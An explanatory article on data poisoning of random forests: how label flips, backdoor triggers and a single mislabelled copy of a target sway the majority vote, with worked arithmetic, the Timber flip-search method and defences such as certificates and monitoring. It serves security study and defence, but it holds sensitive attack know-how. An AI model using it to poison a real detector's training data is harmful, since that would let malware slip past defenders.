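# Ensembles as a defence against data poisoning, and how the majority vote of a random forest can be swayed

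## Random forests, voting and data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes, adds or removes some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An ensemble is a group of models that all classify the same input and combine their answers, usually by majority vote. People have looked to ensembles as a defence because a few bad examples seem unlikely to mislead most of the models. The random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, is one of the best-known kinds.

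Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, cite a survey in which organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. They attribute the exposure to the fact that people who build datasets often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas conventional computer security keeps outsiders away from a system. In security work, some of those outsiders are opponents. Spammers, for instance, regularly adapt to the filters they face, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov remark in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

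Suppose a company sells a malware detector that sorts files into harmful and harmless, and retrains it every month on files that customers submit. Anyone can be a customer, including people who write malware.

### From samples to a decision tree

Each file in the company's collection is a training sample. The detector uses measurements of the file, called features, such as its size, the number of system functions it calls, or how random its bytes look (compressed and encrypted code looks very random). The label is the correct answer for that sample, here "malicious" or "benign". Training uses labelled samples to produce a classifier, a model that takes the features of a new file and returns a label.

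A decision tree is a classifier made of yes-or-no tests on features. To grow one, the training program puts all the samples in one group and tries many ways of splitting it in two, for example at different file sizes. It keeps the split that leaves the labels least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes. Ten files, five malicious and five benign, have an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a split puts the five malicious files and one benign file on one side, and the remaining four benign files on the other, the impurities are 0.28 and 0. Their average, weighted by the number of files on each side, is 0.17, so the split removes two thirds of the impurity.

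The program then splits each of the two groups in the same way, and continues with the groups that result. A group that it splits no further is a leaf. A new file passes down the tree from test to test until it reaches a leaf, and the tree's answer is the majority label among the training samples there. The share of each label in the leaf also serves as its probability, so a leaf with nine malicious files and one benign file gives 90% for "malicious".

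Leaf size depends on the settings. Scikit-learn is a widely used free Python library, and an older page of its documentation, *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, lists defaults with no limit on depth and with leaves as small as a single sample. Trees grown this way fit their training data very closely, and a small change in the data can produce a rather different tree.

### The forest and its vote

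A random forest uses this instability by growing many different trees. For each tree, the program draws a bootstrap sample: it picks a training file at random, puts it back, and repeats until it has made as many draws as there are files in the collection. Some files are drawn more than once and others not at all, so a given file is used in a little under two thirds of the trees on average. According to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, the program also looks for the best split among a random subset of the features each time it splits a tree, whereas for an ordinary tree it would consider all of them.

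The bootstrap part can produce an ensemble of any kind of classifier. This is called bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". An ensemble's base models are the models that vote in it. In a random forest each base model is a tree, but a whole forest can also be a base model in a larger ensemble.

Random forests commonly combine their trees in one of two ways. In Leo Breiman's original 2001 design, each tree votes for one class and the class with the most votes wins. scikit-learn instead averages the trees' class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. The results can differ. If three trees give a file probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for "malicious", voting returns "benign" by two to one, while averaging returns "malicious" because the mean is 0.57.

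When trees are fully grown, averaging their probabilities gives the same result as counting their votes. Mueller (2017), in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, a thread on the library's mailing list, noted that without regularisation (any limit on how far the trees grow) each leaf gives 100% to one class. The average of these zeros and ones is the share of the votes. If a user limits the depth or sets a minimum leaf size, the two methods can give different results, and an attacker can then shift an averaged result without changing the majority in any single leaf.

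The vote margin is the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up. If 70 of 100 trees classify a file as malicious and 30 as benign, the margin is 40. Each tree that switches from "malicious" to "benign" reduces the margin by two, because one class loses a vote and the other gains one. An attacker who wants the file to pass as benign therefore has to switch 21 trees, since 20 would only produce a tie.

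### Kinds of poisoning

Attackers differ in what they want. A rival of the company may want the detector to make as many errors as possible on all sorts of files. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls this indiscriminate poisoning. NIST, the US standards institute, lists it as availability poisoning in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy, because a detector that is wrong often enough is effectively unavailable.

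A malware author would probably prefer a narrower attack. One option is to make the detector miss more malware while it still classifies benign files correctly, so customers have little reason to complain. A targeted attack is narrower still, because the attacker wants the detector to misclassify only one particular file, or a small set of files, and does not care about the rest.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a fixed string of bytes, and submits training files that contain it and end up labelled "benign". If the model learns the association, the attacker can append the string to any piece of malware and have it pass. The model classifies files without the string as usual, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor requires access both to the training data and, later, to the files that the detector examines.

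Attacks also differ in what they change. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training samples but not their features. This would suit someone who can tamper with the company's labelling. If the company's own analysts decide what is malicious, an ordinary customer cannot do that, but does control the contents of the files. Such a customer could use clean-label poisoning, which makes small changes to the features while every label remains correct. Other attacks change both features and labels.

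An attacker may alter existing samples in the collection, insert new ones, or delete some. A customer who submits files would most naturally insert samples, while deleting them requires access to the collection itself. Cinà and colleagues express the poisoned training set as the clean samples plus a set of poisoned ones, a formula that does not account for deletions. Whether a defence covers deletions needs to be checked case by case.

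The poisoning budget is how much of the training set the attacker may alter, stated as a number of samples or as a percentage. Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% as a small amount and up to 30% as a medium one, but those labels can mislead. In a collection of 2,000 files, 10% is 200, but in a collection of a million it is 100,000, which is a great deal of work for one malware author.

Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the type of model and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but Cinà and colleagues consider the assumption useful for evaluating defences because it gives the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only some of this knowledge or none. In most black-box poisoning attacks, the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it and designs poison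 against the substitute, relying on the poison to work against the real model too. An attacker can also send inputs to the real model and use its outputs to refine the attack. For some targeted attacks, it also matters whether the attacker knows which inputs the model will later have to classify, because poison made for one file does not usually work for another.

### Why voting was expected to help

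Ensembles were first justified as a way to reduce ordinary errors. Suppose each tree is wrong on 20% of files and the trees err independently of each other. A majority of three trees is wrong on about 10% of files, and a majority of eleven on about 1%. Real trees are never fully independent, but the random draws and random features make their errors "somewhat decoupled", in the words of scikit-learn's documentation, so some of the errors cancel.

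Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) made an early case, in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, that the same holds when an attacker causes the errors. They treated poisoned samples as outliers, samples that lie far from the others in their class. They argued that a poisoned sample has to be unusual to change what the model learns from the clean data, and that each one needs a large effect because the attacker controls only a few. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers. They also tried weighted bagging, which draws samples that look like outliers less often.

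The full paper, published in the proceedings of a workshop in Naples, *Multiple Classifier Systems* (Sansone, Kittler and Roli, 2011), describes two experiments. The first used a statistical text classifier found in several spam filters, with 10,000 emails for training and 65,419 for testing. The simulated attacker added words typical of legitimate mail to spam messages. Users would still report these messages as spam, so the filter would learn to associate the innocent words with spam and start to block legitimate mail. Poisoned emails made up as much as 20% of the training data, or 2,500 added to the 10,000 clean ones. The second experiment used a detector of attacks on a web server, and Biggio and colleagues stopped at 2% because the poison was so effective.

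The ensembles did only slightly better than a single classifier on clean data, but significantly better on poisoned data in both experiments. In the spam filter, the advantage was marked at poisoning budgets of 8 to 10%. Adding base models, up to 50 for spam, significantly improved results further only in the spam filter. Weighted bagging beat plain bagging, and with one setting the spam filter lost no performance. However, badly estimated weights could make the ensemble worse than plain bagging, even on clean data.

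These results are encouraging, but they apply only partly to random forests. None of the base models was a tree, and the ensembles averaged their outputs instead of counting votes. The simulated attacker also did not adapt to the defence. Biggio and colleagues noted that an attacker could add just a few innocent words to each message so that the poison no longer stood out. They expected such an attacker to need a much larger share of the training data, but they did not test this, and they called the study preliminary.

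### Defences that passed a test and defences with a certificate

An experiment tests a defence only against the attacks the researchers chose, and that choice can decide the result. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained a scikit-learn forest of 100 trees on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave a random 20% of the images random wrong labels, accuracy on clean test images fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%. When they instead added a small white square to the corner of 5% of the images and labelled those images "0", the forest classified every nonzero digit that carried the square as a zero. Its accuracy on clean images was still 94.8%.

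The first of these attacks resembles careless labelling more than the work of an opponent. Cinà and colleagues note that random label flips can do far less damage than the worst possible choice of flips, though finding that choice is computationally intractable, so attackers have to approximate it. Good results against random errors are therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who chooses the samples, and even success against one such attacker may not carry over to the next.

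A certificate partly closes that gap. It is a proven number of poisoned samples below which a given prediction cannot change. If the detector's answer for some file has a certificate of ten, an attacker who alters fewer than ten training samples cannot change it, even with full knowledge of the system and unlimited computing power. Such proofs work by limiting how far each poisoned sample can shift the vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives such a proof for bagging, which Biggio and colleagues had tested nine years earlier.

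A certificate guarantees that a single prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a detector can misclassify a file and still have a large certificate for the wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated size. If the detector classifies 90 out of 100 files correctly, and 60 of those correct answers have certificates of ten or more, its certified accuracy at ten is 60%.

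The number is also cautious. If an attack changes a prediction with 50 poisoned samples, and the same prediction has a certificate of ten, meaning that nine samples are too few, then the two results show only that the smallest number that would change the prediction is somewhere from ten to 50.

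## How poisoned samples reach the trees and turn the vote

A flipped label can change only the trees whose bootstrap samples contain it. If the random choices in training stay the same, every other tree is identical to the one trained on clean data. One poisoned sample's effect on the vote therefore depends first on how many trees are trained on it.

Suppose the malware company has n files and the program makes n draws for each tree. One draw misses a given file with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches 1/e, or 36.8%. The file therefore enters the tree with probability

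1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 63%.

The chance that a given file appears in a tree's bootstrap sample barely depends on the size of the collection. It is 65.1% for ten files and 63.2% for a thousand. *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (Duroux and Scornet, 2016) puts the share of distinct samples in a bootstrap sample at around 63%. In about a quarter of the trees, the file appears at least twice and so has at least twice the weight in training.

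With five poisoned files, the probability that a tree's draws miss all of them is (1 − 5/n)^n, which is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, whether the collection holds two thousand files or a million. So about 99% of the trees train on at least one poisoned file. With ten poisoned files, only about one tree in 22,000 trains on none.

Adding trees does not help, because the program grows the new ones from the same collection. A sample that enters 63 trees out of 100 will enter about 632 out of 1,000. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proved that a forest's error settles at a limit as the number of trees grows, and gave this as the reason extra trees do not cause overfitting. But the limit depends on the training data. Suppose that 60% of the trees the program could grow from a poisoned collection would classify a certain piece of malware as benign. A forest of 11 trees from this collection would then get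 the file wrong about 75% of the time, and a forest of 1,001 trees practically every time. More trees would help only if their errors were independent of the poison, but almost all of the trees contain some poisoned samples.

A tree can be trained on a poisoned sample and still vote as before. To change the tree's vote on a test file, the sample has to change either the label of the leaf where the file ends up or a split on the way there.

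### In the leaf

A leaf returns the majority label of its training samples, so flipping a sample's label directly changes the count. If the leaf holds a single sample, one flip decides the tree's vote on inputs that reach it. Fully grown trees are the easiest to change this way because their leaves are mostly very small.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, point out that a fully grown tree reproduces every label in its bootstrap sample. In a large forest, most trees will have drawn any given training file (with 100 trees, the chance of this is over 99%), so the forest also returns that file's training label. Someone who can flip the label of a file in the company's collection therefore practically decides how the detector classifies that file.

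An attacker usually cares about how a new file is classified, so it matters how far the effect of a flipped label spreads. Wyner and colleagues simulated this with 400 training points spread evenly over a square. The correct class was the same everywhere, but 80 randomly chosen points carried the other label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, was right on 79% of the square, while a forest of 500 trees was right on 94%. In plots of individual trees, the wrong areas were mostly thin strips around the mislabelled points. These strips lay in different places in different trees, so the vote removed most of them. With more points and more features, the forest was right almost everywhere, even though it still returned the wrong label at every mislabelled training point.

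The strips from careless labelling cancel because the wrong labels are scattered. An attacker targeting one particular file has no reason to scatter them, and if the flipped labels all lie close to that file, their strips overlap there.

### At the split

The impurity score that decides the splits also depends on the labels. With two classes, the Gini impurity simplifies to 2pq, where p and q are the shares of malicious and benign files in the group. The gain of a split is the impurity of the group minus the average impurity of the two parts:

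gain = G − [a × G(left) + (1 − a) × G(right)],

where a is the share of the files that go left. The program picks the split with the largest gain.

Suppose the earlier split of five malicious and five benign files, which has a gain of 0.33, is on file size. Suppose also that the best split on byte randomness leaves one benign file among the malicious ones and one malicious file among the benign ones. Each side then has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the gain is only 0.18. Now an attacker flips the label of the stray malicious file to "benign".

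| | Split on file size | Split on randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Sides before the flip | 5 malicious + 1 benign; 4 benign | 4 malicious + 1 benign; 1 malicious + 4 benign |
| Gain before | 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 | 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 |
| Sides after the flip | 4 malicious + 2 benign; 4 benign | 4 malicious + 1 benign; 5 benign |
| Gain after | 0.48 − 0.27 = 0.21 | 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 |

After the attacker flips a file's label, the program splits the tree on random noise. Everything below that split can change too, including the answers for files that look nothing like the mislabelled one.

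One label is a tenth of the data in a group of ten files, but a much smaller share of the larger groups near the top of a tree. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, therefore expect a single flipped label to leave the root split unchanged in most cases and to be more likely to change a split further down. They measured this for forests on four datasets. For each training sample, they found the first split on its path that flipping its label would change, and recorded the share of the training data that reaches that split. How deep the damage starts depends a good deal on the data. In a dataset of molecules and one of spam, more than 60% of the samples had an average share below half, so flipping them would disturb a fairly small part of the tree. In a dataset of wines, fewer than 30% did.

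An attacker can find such flips with little computing. A split's gain depends only on how many samples of each class lie on each side, so a flip can change it in only four ways, depending on whether the sample is malicious or benign and whether it lies on the left or the right. Calzavara and colleagues work through a small example that measures mixing with entropy instead of Gini. The split has a gain of 0.16, and the four kinds of flip would change it to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44. An attacker can compare these gains across all the candidate splits to see which samples are worth flipping, without regrowing any tree.

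Random flips do not have this effect in large samples. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016) proved this for two classes in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*. If every label flips with the same probability η, a group with a share p of malicious files will appear to have a share of p(1 − 2η) + η. Under the Gini formula, the gain of every possible split is then multiplied by (1 − 2η)². With 20% of labels flipped, this factor is 0.36, so the gains of 0.33 and 0.18 above would become 0.12 and 0.06, and file size would still give the better split. In a leaf, the difference between the two class shares is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so the majority stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

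Ghosh and colleagues extend the result to random forests, but it needs many samples in every group. It also does not quite hold for entropy, for which they found a counterexample with 40% of labels flipped. More seriously, the proof requires flips to be independent of the features and the true class. In the example with ten files, the attacker's one flip lowered the gain of the better split and raised the gain of the worse one, which random flips would do only by chance.

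### A vote before and after two flips

The effects on leaves and splits usually come together, and a forest of seven trees is enough to see how they add up. The company has six files:

| File | Size (kB) | Randomness (0 to 8) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 7.6 | malicious |
| B | 75 | 6.1 | malicious |
| C | 45 | 7.0 | malicious |
| D | 85 | 5.7 | malicious |
| E | 60 | 4.5 | benign |
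| F | 20 | 3.0 | benign |

The attacker wants the detector to classify new malware, 50 kB in size with a randomness of 6.0, as benign. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each tree uses only one of the two features and grows until every leaf is pure. Each tree puts a threshold halfway between neighbouring files with different labels, so in effect it gives the new file the label of the closest file in its bootstrap sample. The attacker first flips the label of A to "benign", then that of B.

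| Tree | Feature | Files drawn | Closest | Clean data | A flipped | A and B flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size | A A C D D F | A | malicious | benign | benign |
| 2 | size | A B B E F F | A | malicious | benign | benign |
| 3 | size | B C C D F F | C | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 4 | size | B B D E E F | E | benign | benign | benign |
| 5 | randomness | A B B C F F | B | malicious | malicious | benign |
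| 6 | randomness | B B C D D F | B | malicious | malicious | benign |
| 7 | randomness | A A C D E E | D | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| **Malicious to benign** | | | | **6 to 1** | **4 to 3** | **2 to 5** |

On clean data, "malicious" wins by five votes. Flipping A switches two trees to "benign", which cuts the margin by four, to one. Flipping B switches two more, and "benign" wins by three.

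In tree 6, the new file lies between D and B. Both are originally labelled malicious, so the tree has no threshold between them. Once B is labelled "benign", the program adds a threshold at 5.9, and the new file, at 6.0, falls just on the benign side. The flip therefore creates a new split as well as changing the label in the leaf. Tree 3 also drew B, but its vote stays the same because B's size is far from the new file's. In total, B is in five of the seven trees and changes two votes.

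The result from seven trees could be due to chance. In a very large forest, with the trees split evenly between the two features, the share of votes for "benign" would be about 4% on clean data, 38% after the first flip and 72% after the second. One flip is not enough here because A resembles the new file only in size. If one malicious file had been the closest to the new file in both features, flipping it alone would have been enough, because about two thirds of the trees would have drawn it.

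### Two classes and ten classes

With two classes, every wrong vote goes to the same class. If 60 of 100 trees are wrong about a file, the wrong class wins by 60 to 40. With ten classes, as with handwritten digits, 60 wrong votes spread evenly over the nine wrong digits give each of them six or seven votes, and the right digit still wins with 40. With this even spread, the right digit loses only if more than 90% of the trees are wrong, compared with more than 50% for two classes.

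The same count applies in a leaf. If a fifth of the labels in a pure leaf flip at random, the right class keeps 80%. With two classes, the wrong class gets the other 20%, while with ten classes, each wrong class gets a little over 2%. Having more classes especially helps small leaves, because a few unlucky draws can easily turn an 80% to 20% split into a tie, but seldom do so when the wrong labels all differ.

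This may partly explain why random flips reduced the accuracy of Khan and Abusaqer's forest so little on images with ten classes, while accuracy fell further with every increase in flips on the four two-class datasets in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022). The two experiments also differ in many other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of classes. Breiman's results did not show the same pattern when he changed 5% of the labels at random in nine small datasets. One of his two kinds of forest had its largest relative increase in error, 7.9%, on a dataset with eight classes, and an increase of only 1.8% on a two-class breast cancer dataset. With 5% of labels changed, the correct class usually had a large enough lead to absorb the lost votes, whatever the number of classes.

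An attacker can also remove the advantage by giving all the flipped samples the same wrong label. The wrong votes then go to a single class again, and the correct class can lose once about half of the trees are wrong.

### Leaf size and bootstrap size

A larger minimum leaf size makes each flip count for less. If a leaf holds 45 malicious files and five benign ones, an attacker has to flip 21 of the 45 to change its majority. For random flips, Ghosh and colleagues worked out how many samples m are enough:

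m ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (d²(1 − 2η)²).

Here d is the difference between the two class shares in the clean leaf, η is the flip rate and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong majority. For a leaf that is 90% malicious, with a δ of 1%, the formula gives 40 samples at a flip rate of 20% and 90 samples at 30%. Ghosh and colleagues call the formula loose, and in their simulation leaves of 50 samples seemed enough at a flip rate of 30%. Trees with very small leaves did badly on the flipped labels even with 20,000 training points. More data does not help much if the program keeps splitting it until every leaf is tiny.

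The benefit of large leaves is harder to judge when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Changing the majority in a leaf of 50 samples takes more flips, but the leaf also covers a wider range of files, so each flip counts towards the answers for more of them. In a forest that averages probabilities, each flip in such a leaf moves the tree's probability by two percentage points. Large leaves also blur complicated boundaries between the classes, which lowers accuracy on clean data.

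The size of the bootstrap sample affects how many trees the poison enters. If the program makes k draws for each tree and m of the n training samples are poisoned, a tree receives at least one poisoned sample with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)^k, or roughly 1 − e^(−mk/n).

| Draws per tree, as a share of the training set | Trees with one given poisoned sample | Trees with at least one of five | Trees with at least one of 50 |
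|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

If each tree draws fewer samples than about 69% of the training set's size, a single poisoned sample enters fewer than half of the trees on average, and can no longer overturn a unanimous vote in a typical large forest. This protection weakens quickly as the attacker poisons more samples, because it depends on the average number of poisoned draws per tree, which is mk/n for m poisoned samples, k draws per tree and n training samples. An attacker who controls 1% of the training set gets an average of one poisoned draw into every tree that makes 100 draws, however large the training set is.

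By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* grows 100 trees and makes as many draws for each as there are training samples. Most users probably never change this setting. Because the draws are made with replacement, a tree generally does not see the whole dataset and can miss some of the poisoned samples. Switching off the bootstrap puts every poisoned sample into every tree. Calzavara and colleagues did this in their experiments, which gives the attacker more reach than a standard forest would.

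On clean data, leaf size and bootstrap size are to some extent interchangeable. Duroux and Scornet studied forests that predict numbers instead of classes, and found that fully grown trees on random subsamples do about as well as shallower trees on the whole dataset if the settings are well chosen. The two differ under poisoning, because each of the shallower trees is trained on every poisoned sample. A defender would therefore prefer small subsamples, but larger ones can be more accurate. In their experiments, subsamples of 63% drawn without replacement performed like the ordinary bootstrap, and subsamples of about 90% gave low errors. They suspected that the errors were low because their data contained little noise.

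### A bound on the forest's error

Breiman also proved an upper bound on the share of inputs that a large forest gets wrong. For each input, take the share of trees that vote for the right class and subtract the share that vote for the most popular wrong class. The result is negative when the forest is wrong, unlike the vote margin, which always counts from the winner. Its average over all inputs is the strength of the forest, s. The other quantity is the correlation between trees, ρ̄. With two classes, this is the average correlation between one tree being right about an input and another tree being right about it. If s is positive, then

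error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²) / s².

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with small variance can fall far below its average. The forest is wrong only where the difference in votes, which averages s, falls below zero. The variance of this difference is at most ρ̄(1 − s²), so a low correlation between the trees keeps errors rare.

The formula explains why forests improve when their trees are individually accurate but make different mistakes. It predicts the error poorly, however, and Breiman himself called it "likely to be loose". In one of his simulations, with ten classes and many weak features, the strength was 0.28 and the correlation 0.065. These values give a bound of 76%, while the forest's measured error was 2.8%.

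The inequality gives no guarantee on poisoned data either. Breiman assumed that the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs that the forest will later classify, and poisoned data do not. The inequality would still hold for the poisoned trees if someone measured their strength and correlation on clean, correctly labelled files. But it has no term for the number of poisoned samples, so the company cannot use it to predict how much a given number of them would change either quantity. People often estimate both quantities from the training samples that each tree did not draw. In a poisoned collection, some of those samples also have wrong labels, so a tree that repeats the attacker's label counts as correct.

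Even correct measurements would miss a targeted attack, because strength is an average over all inputs. Suppose the company tests its detector on 10,000 files, and an attacker changes the vote on one of them from unanimously right to unanimously wrong. The difference between the shares of right and wrong votes for that file goes from 1 to −1, which lowers the forest's strength by 0.0002.

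## What attacks on random forests have achieved

### Random flips and a white square

Flipping labels at random takes the least effort, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or the other samples. Khan and Abusaqer's forest withstood such flips on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small pictures of clothes. They also tried two linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and decide by weighted sums.

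| Model | Accuracy lost to 20% random flips, MNIST | Same, Fashion-MNIST | Success of a backdoor in 5% of samples, MNIST | Same, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.75 points | 0.20 points | 100% | 99.2% |
| Logistic regression | 7.05 points | 5.00 points | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.95 points | 6.00 points | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The forest withstood random label flips far better than the linear classifiers did. Its losses were too small to distinguish easily from chance. With 2,000 test images, 0.75 points is only 15 images, and the experiment used a single random seed. On both datasets, the forest did slightly better with 10% of labels flipped than with 5%. Having ten classes also helped, because random wrong labels are spread over nine wrong answers.

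None of this protected the forest from the backdoor attack, which takes more effort because the attacker has to alter images as well as labels. The attacker added a white square, three by three pixels, to the corner of each altered image. The smallest attack altered 400 training images. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest's accuracy on clean images was 84.55% both before and after the attack.

The way trees choose their splits probably explains the difference. Ordinary digits leave that corner black, so any one of the nine pixels separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. Suppose a group in a tree holds clean sevens and a few sevens with the square and the label "0". A split on one of the nine pixels removes all the impurity, so the program picks such a split whenever one is available. By default, scikit-learn considers 28 random pixels out of 784 at each split, and these include at least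 one of the nine about 28% of the time. The probability that this happens at least once in ten splits is 96%. After such a split, a test image with the square goes to the poisoned side, whatever digit it shows.

Images with randomly flipped labels share no feature like a backdoor trigger, so the trees have to isolate them one by one, and the majority vote removes most of the damage. A forest's stability under random flips is therefore not evidence of how it will respond to a backdoor.

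Random label flips do more damage on security data with two classes. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, forests lost more accuracy as more labels were flipped on four datasets, including one of Android malware, where the forest had scored 98.8% on clean data. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a forest with gradient boosting, logistic regression and a neural network, each retrained on poisoned network traffic, and reports that their resilience differed.

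A defender can use such losses to detect poisoning. Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks*, suggest that anyone who retrains a forest regularly should watch for significant changes in its performance as a sign of poisoned labels. Their experiments with random forests supported the idea, and it would suit the malware company, which retrains every month. It would not have caught Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor in 5% of the digits, though, because accuracy on clean images rose by 0.05 points.

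### One mislabelled copy

An attacker may need to poison only one training sample to make a random forest misclassify a single target input. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, mainly studied large pretrained models for tables, but also attacked a random forest for comparison. The attack replaces a randomly chosen training sample with an exact copy of the target and gives the copy the wrong label.

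Alparslan used 30 public datasets with two classes and between 432 and 2,400 training samples, so one sample was at most 0.23% of the data. The forest used scikit-learn's default settings, with 100 fully grown trees. It classified 1,235 of the targets correctly on clean data. When one mislabelled copy of the target was added to the training set, the forest got 98.7% of these wrong. When the copy had the right label, no correct prediction became wrong, so the errors came from the wrong label rather than the copying.

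The bootstrap arithmetic predicts this result. About 63 of the 100 trees draw the copy. Because the copy and the target have identical features, no split can separate them, and each of those trees puts the target in a pure leaf with the wrong label. These trees form a majority even if all the others vote correctly. The attack failed on only 16 targets, each of which had an exact duplicate with the right label in the training data. Any tree that drew both the duplicate and the copy put them in the same leaf, where their labels conflicted.

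The attack worked less well on other models. CatBoost, which uses gradient boosting (each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), misclassified 52% of its targets after one copy and 93% after three. Logistic regression misclassified 1.8% after one copy. It fits the same few weights to all the samples together, so a single sample barely changes them.

Khan and Abusaqer found the opposite order of models with random flips, where logistic regression lost several times as much accuracy as the forest. The two studies used different data, and Alparslan cautions that the 30 datasets were ones on which the pretrained models did well, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the reversal makes sense, because the vote can usually correct the scattered errors that random flips cause, whereas a wrong label exactly on the target gives the attacker a majority.

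In practice, the attacker has to know the target's features in advance and get the wrong label into the training data. Knowing the features is easy for malware authors, who can submit the same file they plan to distribute. Getting it mislabelled depends on who labels the files. If the company's analysts do, the malware author has to get the file past them once.

A company could also search its training data for exact duplicates of each new file before trusting the answer. This would expose every attack in the experiment, but on clean data it would raise a false alarm for 2.1% of inputs on average, mostly because a few datasets contain many duplicates. Alparslan chose exact copies because no training sample can lie closer to the target, and did not look for attacks that evade such a check. A poisoned file that differs from the target in one feature would evade it. The number of trees that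 file could sway depends on how close the nearest genuine files are to the target.

### Searching for the most damaging flips

An attacker who wants to lower a forest's overall accuracy has no single target to copy and must find out which labels matter most. Calzavara and colleagues designed their attack, Timber, for an attacker who has full knowledge of the training data, the training program and its settings, and can flip a fixed number of labels.

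An attacker can't try every combination of label flips, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten labels among 1,000. A greedy search is more practical. The attacker flips one label, retrains the tree, records its accuracy and restores the label, then does the same for every other sample. The attacker keeps the flip that lowered accuracy the most and repeats the search for the next one. With 5,000 samples and 500 flips, this can still require training 2.5 million trees.

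Timber finds the same label flips as the ordinary greedy search with less computation. A flip can change the tree only from the first split it alters downward, so the attacker regrows only that part. A faster version starts with the samples that require the least regrowing and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy by any amount. On a dataset of 4,601 emails, choosing flips for 10% of the training set took almost seven hours with the ordinary greedy search, about three hours with Timber and 15 minutes with the faster version.

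The method also works on random forests because their trees grow independently. For each candidate flip, the attacker regrows the affected part of every tree and measures the accuracy of the whole forest. Gradient boosting would be harder to attack this way, since a flip that changes one tree also changes the errors that later trees correct.

Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of seven to 15 trees, much smaller than the default of 100 and grown without the bootstrap. They flipped between 1% and 10% of the labels, all from the class that the forest was meant to detect, such as spam. Their main measure was the F1 score. If TP is the number of positives that the forest finds, FN the number it misses and FP the number of false alarms, then

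F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds nothing scores 0. With flips amounting to 10% of the training set, Timber had the following effect, without a defence and with each of two defences:

| Dataset | Trees | F1, clean data | F1 after Timber | With relabelling | With an ensemble of forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
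| Wine | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (emails) | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The fall on Musk2 is dramatic, but the budget was large relative to the positive class. That class makes up only about 15% of the dataset, so flipping 10% of the training labels changes about two thirds of it. Even flips chosen at random within the class would have mislabelled most of its samples. Spambase better shows what a clever choice of flips can do, because the same budget covers about a quarter of the spam.

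The class sizes also explain why accuracy is a poor way to detect the damage here. On Musk2 it fell only from 96% to 88%, because most of the molecules are negative and the forest still classified nearly all of those correctly. The accuracy and F1 score together show that the forest found only about a quarter of the positives.

It is less clear how much Timber gains over random flips, because Calzavara and colleagues tried random flips but left out the figures, explaining that the attack did poorly at these budgets. They do give figures for two quick attacks that ignore the model. One ranks samples by an entropy score, and the other clusters them and uses distances. Both did consistently worse than Timber. On Musk2, the better of the two lowered F1 to 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Timber and 0.34 for its faster version. The faster version did more damage than Timber on this dataset, which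 shows that a greedy search does not always find the most damaging set of flips.

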